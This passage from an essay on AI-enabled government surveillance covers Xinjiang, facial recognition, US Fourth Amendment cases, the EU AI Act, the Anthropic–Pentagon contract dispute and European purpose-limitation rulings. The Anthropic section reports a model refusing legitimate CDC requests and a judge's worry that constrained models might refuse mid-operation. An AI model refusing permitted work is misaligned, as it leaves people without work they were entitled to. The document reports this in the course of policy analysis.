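- being related to someone who had got a new phone number

Using WhatsApp was not a crime under Chinese law, and no law limited how long people could stay abroad. But a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said the police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them the app had come with the phone, which he got in the foreign country where he lived. They asked for a receipt, and she sent one. Shortly afterward they took him to a camp.

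Another man, Alim, had spent several weeks in a police detention center. For a week after his release he could go anywhere, and then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to keep out of public places. When he said he'd had no trouble the week before, an officer answered, "They update the list every day," but nobody told him how to get off it.

China says it uses these systems to fight terrorism, and Xinjiang has had attacks, including a market bombing in 2014. Some rules may have had a security purpose. For example, one explanation on the electricity menu was that a person owned tools with no reasonable domestic use, which might indicate a bomb workshop. Investigating someone because her cousin changed phone numbers is harder to justify. Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, without logging in or seeing the central system, so it couldn't tell how often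 each rule led to a detention.

Much of the platform seemed to run on simple "if this, then investigate" rules, and it needed enormous numbers of officials to follow them. One official complained that his colleagues' eyes were red from the work. AI could do much of that work now. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. The proposal is not evidence that anyone built the system.

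### Facial recognition and protest

Evidence from the rest of China suggests that local governments also buy surveillance technology to control protest. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues, combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local governments bought significantly more facial recognition technology, along with high-resolution cameras.

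Finding out whether the purchases reduced protest was harder, because governments buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore suggest that the cameras had no effect on protest, or even increased it. Beraja and his colleagues used the weather, which no government controls. Good weather tends to bring people out to protest, but it did so less in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The researchers also checked whether differences in wealth could explain this.

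The result is good but indirect evidence that the technology suppresses unrest. It doesn't show whether police arrested the organizers or people stayed home, and "unrest" can include violence that any government would want to stop. The study also found that companies produced about 49% more software after winning these contracts, including products for private customers. A government that buys cameras to control protesters may therefore help pay for better cameras.

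The case of Nikolay Glukhin shows how this can happen to one person. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison, holding a banner about the charges. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration using a "quickly assembled" object.

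Russian law didn't require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin couldn't prove that they had used it on him. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2023 that the police had used it. This was partly because the government offered no other explanation for how quickly they had found him. The court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by law.

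The Russian state runs the cameras and also writes the rules. Glukhin had broken one of those rules, so by the standard of the nothing-to-hide argument, the cameras worked as they should.

### When the idea of a suspect changes

Democracies, not just authoritarian governments like those of China and Russia, have collected files on people who broke no law. During the Vietnam War, the US Army's Continental US Intelligence program monitored and infiltrated civil rights organizations, antiwar demonstrations and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security, it ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The Supreme Court declined to review the program in *Laird v. Tatum*.

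The Army had begun this work for a plausible reason, since officials who might have to send soldiers into a rioting city wanted to know what they would find there. The same reasoning then justified watching anyone who might organize a large crowd, and later, people who merely held strong opinions about the war.

Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the program in 1970, and Senate hearings followed. A defender can fairly say that this is how a democracy should correct itself, but the correction came after the Army had made the files, and it depended on an insider who objected. In a program with 1,500 agents, many people might object. If software can do most of the watching and reading, far fewer people will know enough to do so.

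The American government's idea of a suspect is changing again. In 2025 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, whose stated aim is to combat domestic terrorism. Just Security reads it as broad enough to reach groups and people because of their views. The memorandum calls for using the law on foreign agents to investigate organizations and funders that support supposedly anti-fascist views, including anti-American, anti-capitalist and anti-Christian ones. The administration has also labeled some foreign groups terrorists, which could allow intelligence agencies to investigate Americans with even remote ties to them.

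Just Security points out that an analyst with an LLM could ask who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against ICE. It gives no example of an analyst doing so, and a memorandum about terrorism doesn't make an opinion a crime. But someone who donated to a charity or signed a petition in 2019 couldn't have known what the memorandum would contain. An agency can apply a new definition to old records immediately, and the people in those records can't go back and behave differently. The Constitution forbids the government to punish someone for an act that was legal when she did it, but not to become suspicious of her because of it.

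### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that surveillance gives power to whoever holds the data, but thinks privacy is the wrong remedy. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two future cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any street camera, for example to check that nobody is following them home, and citizens can also watch what happens inside police headquarters. Brin thinks cameras will spread whatever the law says, because they are cheap and useful. He expects laws against them would mostly stop ordinary people from using them, while the rich and powerful carried on in secret.

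Events since then have partly supported him. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the department first described the death as a "medical incident," but a teenager's phone video showed what had really happened. Because a website had published police search logs, Marci Bakely found out how often a police chief had looked up her car. A rule that kept everybody's records secret would not have helped in either case.

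Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information doesn't produce equal power. If a police officer demands a driver's identification, he can use it to search her records and arrest her. Seeing his badge number in return gives her no comparable power. Brin's proposal can survive this objection if she can take the badge number to a court or newspaper able to punish him. It therefore depends on citizens being able to see what the powerful do, and on independent institutions acting on what citizens find.

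Xinjiang shows why the second matters. The police app there logged its users' locations and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. These officials were closely monitored, but by superiors who wanted more investigations.

Brin's city also exposes people to their neighbors. A gay teenager in a hostile town might gain little from being able to watch the police if his classmates can watch him. Brin answers that voyeurs would be visible too, much as restaurant diners avoid staring because others would notice. That helps the teenager if the town disapproves of staring more than of him.

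### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Brin's city might still fail to stop a person who prepares an attack alone at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preventing such attacks could one day require watching everyone. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilization that invented it. Luckily, nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

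Suppose only one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 attackers. Punishing them afterward would be useless, and a warrant requires suspicion, which the police might not have until too late. Banning glass or metal would be hopeless. If people can make the weapon in a kitchen, the only remaining way to stop them might be to see into every kitchen.

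Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag," a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted video and sound to computers. AI interprets the feed as it arrives, and if something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews it and can send help or police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can conceal identities until they are needed for an investigation. Software and other people monitor the officers.

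This is the strongest case for mass surveillance because it doesn't rest on the false claim that innocent people lose nothing. It also counters the usual complaint about false alarms. When each missed attacker could destroy a city, a government might reasonably accept thousands of mistaken visits to catch one more. But the system would then also have to catch nearly every attacker, and one that caught 99% of the 8,000 would still miss 80.

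Bostrom's argument is also conditional, as he doesn't claim that anyone has drawn such a ball or recommend handing out the tags now. He warns that building the capacity for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it, because a despotic government with such a system might become impossible to remove. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates and giving each official only the information needed for a legitimate decision.

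Those safeguards are close to what Pettit and Skinner ask for, although Bostrom starts from a very different worry. They would have to be stronger than those of any existing program, because people couldn't take off the tag and the mistake might be permanent. A government could replace the independent parties with loyal ones, as governments have often done with judges. A case for watching kitchens to prevent the destruction of cities supports a surveillance system only if something guarantees that the system will never be used to look for unpaid fines or unannounced protests.

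## Warrants, bans and contract limits on surveillance

Bostrom's safeguards are hypothetical, but some existing rules determine whether a government may watch a person at all. The oldest is the warrant requirement. Before a search, the police must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and describe what they will search. Requiring a warrant partly accommodates the nothing-to-hide argument, because the police can look closely at people they have reason to suspect but must leave everyone else alone. In the United States, this requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment, which covers only "searches" and seizures, and for decades the courts held that getting someone's records from a company was usually not a search.

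### From dialed numbers to a month of driving

Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people who voluntarily give information to someone else can't reasonably expect to keep it from the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialed, and the Court reasoned that he had accepted the risk that the company would pass them on. The government later relied on that ruling to justify collecting the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. Courts applying the doctrine assess each disclosure separately, as people do when they make the strong form of the nothing-to-hide argument.

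The main legal alternative is the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations together can be a search even when each alone is not. It entered Fourth Amendment law through the case of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer whose car investigators tracked by GPS for 28 days. Anyone on the street could have seen the car at any moment, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that no passer-by would have seen the whole month of driving, and that the month revealed far more than any one trip.

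The Supreme Court agreed in 2012 that the tracking was a search, but the majority relied on the fact that investigators had trespassed by attaching a device to the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, also thought that tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. None of them said how long was too long, though Justice Samuel Alito wrote that four weeks surely was. The lack of a clear limit is the theory's main weakness, because an officer has to know before she starts whether she needs a warrant. It's also unclear whether three days of tracking by one agency should be added to three days by another.

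In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to records that a company already held. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over a suspect's cell-site records, which show which antennas a phone connected to and when. By five votes to four, the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. The majority stressed that people carry phones everywhere. It also stressed that the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody had suspected at the time, which is the same ability that intelligence agencies value in bulk collection.

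The ruling was narrow. The majority left the 1970s cases in place, said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras, and did not consider collection for national security. An appeals court still upheld Timothy Carpenter's conviction because the investigators had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

### Two hours of location data

After *Carpenter*, police knew they needed a warrant to get records of someone's movements over a week, but not whether they needed one for an afternoon. The US Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

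In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. This one directed Google to search Location History, a service that recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. It worked in three steps:

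1. Google gave the police nameless records for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police picked nine of these, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google supplied the users' names. One of them was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

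The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this because even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political meeting, and because the police had chosen their two hours from a complete location record. Location History was also more revealing than the data in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 meters an average of 720 times a day, while the *Carpenter* data placed a phone within an area of up to four square miles an average of 101 times a day.

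The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to do so and had warned Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" otherwise. She added that the prompt did not say how often Google would record their location. People use Location History as a kind of personal journal, she wrote, much like emails or photographs stored on a company's servers.

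Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property rights. Alito, in dissent, argued that an order to produce documents is never a search and that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect records held by someone else. He also thought the ruling was pointless in this case because the lower court would probably still admit the evidence under the good-faith rule.

*Chatrie* solves one problem with the mosaic theory. If even two hours of phone location data require a warrant, courts don't have to decide how many hours of tracking are enough to require one. But the Court left the appeals court to decide the harder question of whether this warrant was valid. A geofence search starts with a place and looks at everyone in it, so it is a small version of mass surveillance. Hardly any geofence warrant could be valid if police needed probable cause to suspect each phone's owner,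 but they could get one for almost any crime if they only had to show that the culprit probably had a phone. Most of the appeals judges who had called this a search also thought the warrant was defective.

By then, Google had made the question less urgent. It received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for that data. The change didn't depend on any judge's view of probable cause, but it protects people only from searches of Google's copy, and only as long as the company keeps the new design.

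It is also unclear how far *Chatrie* reaches beyond location data. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches. Fallon, a business litigator, cites *Kurtz* as a sign that some courts still apply the third-party doctrine aggressively. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, because a person's searches can reveal at least as much as her location and are stored on the same company's servers as the emails that Kagan called private.

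### Same cameras, opposite rulings

License plate cameras are a better test of the mosaic theory than phones because they record a car only when it passes one of them. Two rulings on these cameras, reported within two weeks of each other in October 2026, reached opposite results.

*US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) describes a traffic stop in Tulsa County, Oklahoma. A deputy followed Melisa Kyle's SUV only because it had California plates. He searched for it in Flock's network and got more than 50 records of her movements over a month, including a short trip to the California border. He lawfully stopped her for following another car too closely, but when she refused a search, he held her there to wait for a police dog. Officers found what prosecutors say was methamphetamine for sale. Judge Sara Hill ruled that both the extended stop and the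 Flock search were unconstitutional, and excluded the evidence gathered after the Flock search began. She called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance."

In the second case, two nonprofits challenged San Jose, which has nearly 500 cameras, for searching its license plate records without warrants. Nishar and Crocker (2026) reported in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that a California trial court dismissed the case. They work for EFF, which represents the nonprofits and plans to appeal. They say the court disregarded the importance of Supreme Court rulings on how invasive it is to combine data on a person over time.

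The cases differed in scope and evidence as well as in their judges. Hill involved one driver, one search and a list of what the search returned. The nonprofits challenged a whole city's practice and lost before a trial could establish what the searches reveal about particular people. But the main legal disagreement is about which precedent fits. Courts that allow these searches rely on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police followed a car with the help of a hidden radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads can't expect to keep a trip private. Judges will apply *Knotts* if they think a plate search resembles following a car, and *Carpenter* if they think it resembles pulling a stored file on the driver.

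Most judges have so far followed *Knotts*. According to Constantin, nearly every court to consider the question has ruled that license plate searches don't require a warrant, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma. Hill's ruling doesn't bind any of them, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

The majority view is defensible. Location History would have produced about 21,600 records of a phone in a month, against the 50 or so of Kyle's car. Cameras also can't follow a driver into a clinic, and few people think of their plate sightings as a journal. But the police in *Knotts* couldn't look up where the car had been the month before. They had to choose whom to follow and then follow him. The Tulsa deputy became curious about a car and could immediately see where it had been for weeks. *Carpenter* treated that ability as a reason to require a warrant, and it doesn't depend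 on having a record every two minutes, since fifty sightings were enough to show a trip across several states.

When the deputy ran the search, all he knew about Kyle was where her car was registered, and he could have done the same to any tourist. That holds even if the charges are true and Kyle, as a defender of the nothing-to-hide argument might say, did have something to hide. When a search turns up nothing, the tourist rarely learns of it and has no evidence to ask a judge to exclude. Courts therefore mostly set the rules for searching innocent people in cases where the police found evidence against someone.

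### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Even a strict warrant rule may not apply if the government buys the data. As Just Security explains, agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers only records they compel a company to produce, not records they buy from brokers. The police can therefore need a warrant to demand someone's location history from a phone company, while an agency can buy the same history without a court order from a firm that got it from a weather app. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing histories.

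The agencies' argument is stronger than it may sound. The Fourth Amendment limits the government's power to obtain information by force, and a willing seller isn't being forced. A police officer can read a newspaper or buy a map without a warrant, and it would be strange if she needed one to buy data that any marketer can buy.

Both sides can quote *Chatrie*. Kagan wrote in one passage that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information," which helps the agencies, and in another that they conduct a search "when they acquire that information," which would cover a purchase. Her reasoning favors the second reading. If using an ordinary app doesn't mean giving up one's privacy from the government, it shouldn't matter whether the government orders the app's owner to hand over the data or pays for it. But the police in that case had a warrant and bought nothing, so the Court didn't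 have to decide whether a purchase is a search.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain kinds of sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. Similar bills, including the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, were pending in the summer of 2026. Any that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

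Such a law would in practice ban agencies from buying bulk data. A judge can approve a request for one suspect's movements, but no one could show probable cause for the movements of everybody who uses a prayer app. That is a good reason to support the bills for anyone who thinks agencies shouldn't have such data, and to oppose them for anyone who thinks an agency can hold it safely, as the Defense Intelligence Agency says it does. The bills' protection also depends on when courts require a warrant, so if courts decide that license plate sightings or web searches don't need one, agencies may still be free to buy them.

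In the meantime, the agencies mostly apply their own rules. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data. According to Just Security, the policy doesn't classify location data as sensitive, and it leaves each agency to decide, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal details.

### What Europe bans outright

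The European Union has gone further and banned some uses of AI regardless of who owns the data. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a short list of bans that took effect in February 2025. Three of them concern surveillance most directly.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Police use in public places | Searches for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; suspects in listed serious crimes |
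| Face scraping | Building or expanding face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras | Collecting pictures of particular people |
| Crime prediction | Judging how likely someone is to offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | Helping a person assess a suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |

Before its police can use the exceptions for live facial recognition, a country must pass a law permitting it, and the police may look only for specific people. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The listed crimes include murder, rape and armed robbery, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under such rules, police in London could probably still use live cameras to look for a man wanted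 for rape, but not for everyone under a court restriction. The rules would also bar police from using live cameras to find a man who had carried a cardboard figure on the metro without giving notice.

The Act is less strict about searches of stored pictures, even though these searches led to most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States. It classes them as "high-risk," so police may use them if they follow certain rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, but its proposal didn't loosen any of the three bans.

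The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling. A system that labels a man dangerous because of his age, neighborhood and debts would break it. If the police add one relevant fact, such as a witness's report of seeing him near a burglary, they can argue that the software is only helping an officer assess evidence. An officer who approves nearly every score could make a similar argument, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the decision had rested on the profile alone.

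A list of banned practices is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Another of the Act's bans covers using biometric data, such as faces, to work out someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation, but not working out the same things from what a person writes. An official who asked an LLM to identify which teachers are probably gay from their posts wouldn't break any of the bans described here, though other European laws may cover this.

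The largest gap in the EU AI Act is national security. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a contractor runs them. EU governments insist that national security is their own responsibility, so a law without this exclusion would probably never have passed. The exclusion means the strictest AI bans in the democratic world don't cover the agencies with the most powerful surveillance tools.

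### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, one AI supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit how national security agencies use its model, Claude. The court record describes this attempt in unusual detail, and much of that account is undisputed. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

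In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law wasn't written to address how AI changes what surveillance can do, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

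The two sides met on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

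The Pentagon maintained that the restriction on surveillance was unnecessary. Its chief technology officer said that law and department policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. But Just Security reports that the Pentagon doesn't count its large purchases of Americans' data as mass domestic surveillance, and the government considers those purchases lawful. Under an "any lawful use" contract, an analyst could therefore buy a year of location histories and have an LLM list everyone who attended a certain church and a certain protest. A contract that forbade mass surveillance of Americans might rule that out, depending on who interpreted it.

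The Pentagon's better argument is about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a military can't easily plan around a supplier's reading of a vague phrase. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions. If he is right, the idea was impractical for an army. Still, the Pentagon's argument is a much better reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, than to punish Anthropic.

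OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The terms it first published allowed all lawful purposes and barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After criticism, it published revised wording in March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The revised ban covers deliberately tracking Americans with commercially bought personal data.

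On paper, that clause covers the gap in existing law that most worried Anthropic. But its wording about intent is weak, because an analyst looking for a foreign agent could run an LLM over millions of Americans' records and say that he wasn't deliberately tracking any of them. The clause is also worded as consistent with existing law, so someone could argue that it forbids only what is already illegal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater," though he was a competitor who had just lost the business. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use."

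### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing official policy, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

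The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to treat the company as a risk after it refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

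Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. These lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so a final victory for Anthropic wouldn't make it illegal to analyze purchased data with another company's model.

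### What a contract can secure

Undisputed evidence in Lin's ruling showed that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The military version does record risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the system can't block anything. This evidence helped Anthropic in court because it refuted the government's claim that the company might secretly disable or alter Claude during an operation. It also means that the ban on mass surveillance was, in Lin's words, a "purely contractual limit." If an analyst had broken it on a classified network, Anthropic would probably never have known.

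A company could instead train its model to refuse. That limit would work even where the company can't see how the model is used, but it would sometimes stop legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the public version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Katsas worried about a refusal of that kind in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon therefore has more reason to reject the limits that would best protect the public than to reject a contract clause that no outsider can check.

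Even an unenforceable clause can help. It gives a government lawyer a reason to say no and a whistleblower a written promise to cite, and a company that learns of a breach can refuse to renew. A clause can also take effect within weeks, while a bill to close the purchase loophole has been stuck in Congress for years. But the people whose data is analyzed aren't parties to the contract and generally can't sue over it. Anthropic's clause covered only Americans, and it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, which includes messages between foreigners and Americans.

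A customer as large as the Pentagon can also take its business elsewhere, as it did. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will remember that when they negotiate. A supplier's refusal would constrain the government much more if every other capable supplier also refused, but an agency could still run a model that anyone can download. A law against the surveillance would bind the agency whichever model it used.

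## Purpose limitation and whether it survives AI analysis

European law restricts what companies and governments may do with personal data they hold, whichever AI model they use. The main restriction is purpose limitation, which allows them to use data only for specified purposes and compatible ones. If everyone followed this rule strictly, the fifth assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument, that data serve only the purpose given, would be nearly true. American intelligence agencies work under looser rules with a similar aim. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules when software could find only what someone had told it to look for.

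### How the European rule works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organization to state a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose before it collects personal data. It may then collect only the data it needs for that purpose. To use the data for something else later, it needs the person's consent, a statute that permits the new use, or good grounds for thinking the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The regulation lists five factors for judging compatibility. The table applies them to a supermarket that holds purchase records from loyalty cards.

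| Factor | Deciding how much bread to stock | Selling the records to a health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close | Very weak |
| Context, including the customers' relationship with the organization | Customers expect a shop to do this | Customers don't expect a grocer to inform insurers |
| Nature of the data | Mostly trivial | Purchases can reveal illness or pregnancy |
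| Possible consequences for customers | Almost none | Higher premiums |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | The shop doesn't need names | The insurer does |

These factors overlap substantially with Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. But the regulation doesn't weight them, and the organization that wants to reuse the data makes the first assessment itself.

Police follow a separate EU directive from 2016, which also requires a specific purpose but replaces the compatibility test with a looser one. Police may reuse data for any other task in preventing or prosecuting crime, as long as a law authorizes it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. They can therefore use a burglary victim's statement in an analysis of local gangs. Neither law covers what intelligence agencies do for national security.

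### Where the rule gives way

An organization can state a purpose so broad that almost any use fits it. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators advised that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. "Preventing fraud" is a good purpose and harder to object to, but a government could use it to justify examining nearly any record about anyone.

Legislatures can also make exceptions. Germany's residence law requires welfare offices to tell the immigration authorities about people they learn are in the country illegally. An undocumented patient who asks a welfare office to pay for planned treatment therefore risks deportation, much like the Medicaid patients whose addresses went to ICE. Because the law requires the disclosure, the office doesn't have to consider whether the two purposes are compatible. A court could find such a statute disproportionate,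 but only if somebody challenged it.

Inference causes a different problem because nobody collects an inferred fact, so nobody states a purpose for collecting it. European law partly addresses this by treating inference as a use of the original data, which also needs a lawful purpose. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian declarations of interests, the EU Court of Justice also held that the name of a person's partner can count as sensitive data because it may reveal sexual orientation. This reasoning protects people, but it is hard to limit. If an LLM can infer someone's politics or health from ordinary messages, nearly every message becomes sensitive, and organizations can't give everything special treatment.

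### What European courts have required

Courts have tested these principles against automated analysis in three major cases. The first concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch program for finding people likely to commit benefit, tax or labor fraud. When a city and other agencies asked for a search of a neighborhood, a foundation combined their records, replaced names with codes and ran a secret risk model on the data. It then restored the names of people the model flagged, and government inspectors examined those cases further. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, education and housing. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, had remarked that it could hardly think of any personal data the list left out.

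In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was important and that the government could use new technology for it. But the government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behavior to it, and didn't tell people that it had flagged them. Nobody outside the government could check whether the model needed so much data or whether it discriminated against poor and immigrant neighborhoods. The court considered purpose limitation along with other data protection principles, and found that the law had too few safeguards for the amount of data involved.

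The government didn't appeal, and it abandoned SyRI. But the judges had objected to one law's safeguards, which left room for another law. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved one that critics called "Super SyRI." That law, which took effect in 2025, lets several partnerships of public bodies pool and analyze data on problems such as organized crime and money laundering.

In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on passenger name records, the booking details that airlines must send to governments. Under an EU directive, each country compares these records with police databases and with preset criteria that might reveal unknown terrorists or serious criminals. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches.

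The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. Governments may use the records only against terrorism and against serious crime connected with air travel. The court ruled out two other uses that Belgium's law had allowed, border control and monitoring by the intelligence services. After six months, governments must delete a passenger's records unless they have objective grounds to connect that passenger with such crimes.

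The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each one, without human review, because the directive requires criteria to be fixed in advance. It added that a passenger flagged by an opaque system might never find out why, and so couldn't effectively challenge the result. An agency could argue that its LLM isn't self-learning, since most LLMs don't change while people use them. But the model would probably still fail the requirement of fixed criteria, because nobody can list the criteria it applies when someone asks it which passengers look suspicious.

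Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. Other countries have been slow to comply, and in March 2025 the EU's data protection regulators were still setting out what national authorities needed to change.

Germany's Constitutional Court went further in February 2023. Police in Hesse had used software built on Palantir's Gotham thousands of times a year to link their databases, which also contained the names of witnesses, victims and people who had reported crimes. The police had collected all of this data lawfully, so a defender of the software could say it only showed them what they already had.

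The court rejected that view. Under its earlier rulings, police who wanted to reuse data from especially intrusive surveillance for a new purpose generally had to show that they could lawfully have collected it again for that purpose. The court now held that this test isn't enough for automated analysis, because linking files can produce knowledge that no single file contains, including a detailed profile of a person with one click. It therefore treated the analysis as a separate intrusion from the original collection.

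The seriousness of that intrusion depends on what data the software uses and how it analyzes them. Complex or self-learning methods count as more serious. A law that permits almost any data and any method may allow analysis only if there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the law limits the data and methods, police may need less reason to start. The Hesse law and a similar one in Hamburg failed because they allowed nearly unlimited analysis without requiring such a danger.

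This is the most useful of the three judgments for dealing with LLMs, because it applies even when every record was lawfully collected and serves a police purpose. It also gives governments a reason to choose narrower tools. But use of the software has kept spreading. Hesse rewrote its law in 2023, Bavaria began using Palantir's software, and in November 2025 Baden-Württemberg passed a law permitting such analysis. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, challenged the Bavarian law in July 2025.

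### How Section 702 limits the use of Americans' messages

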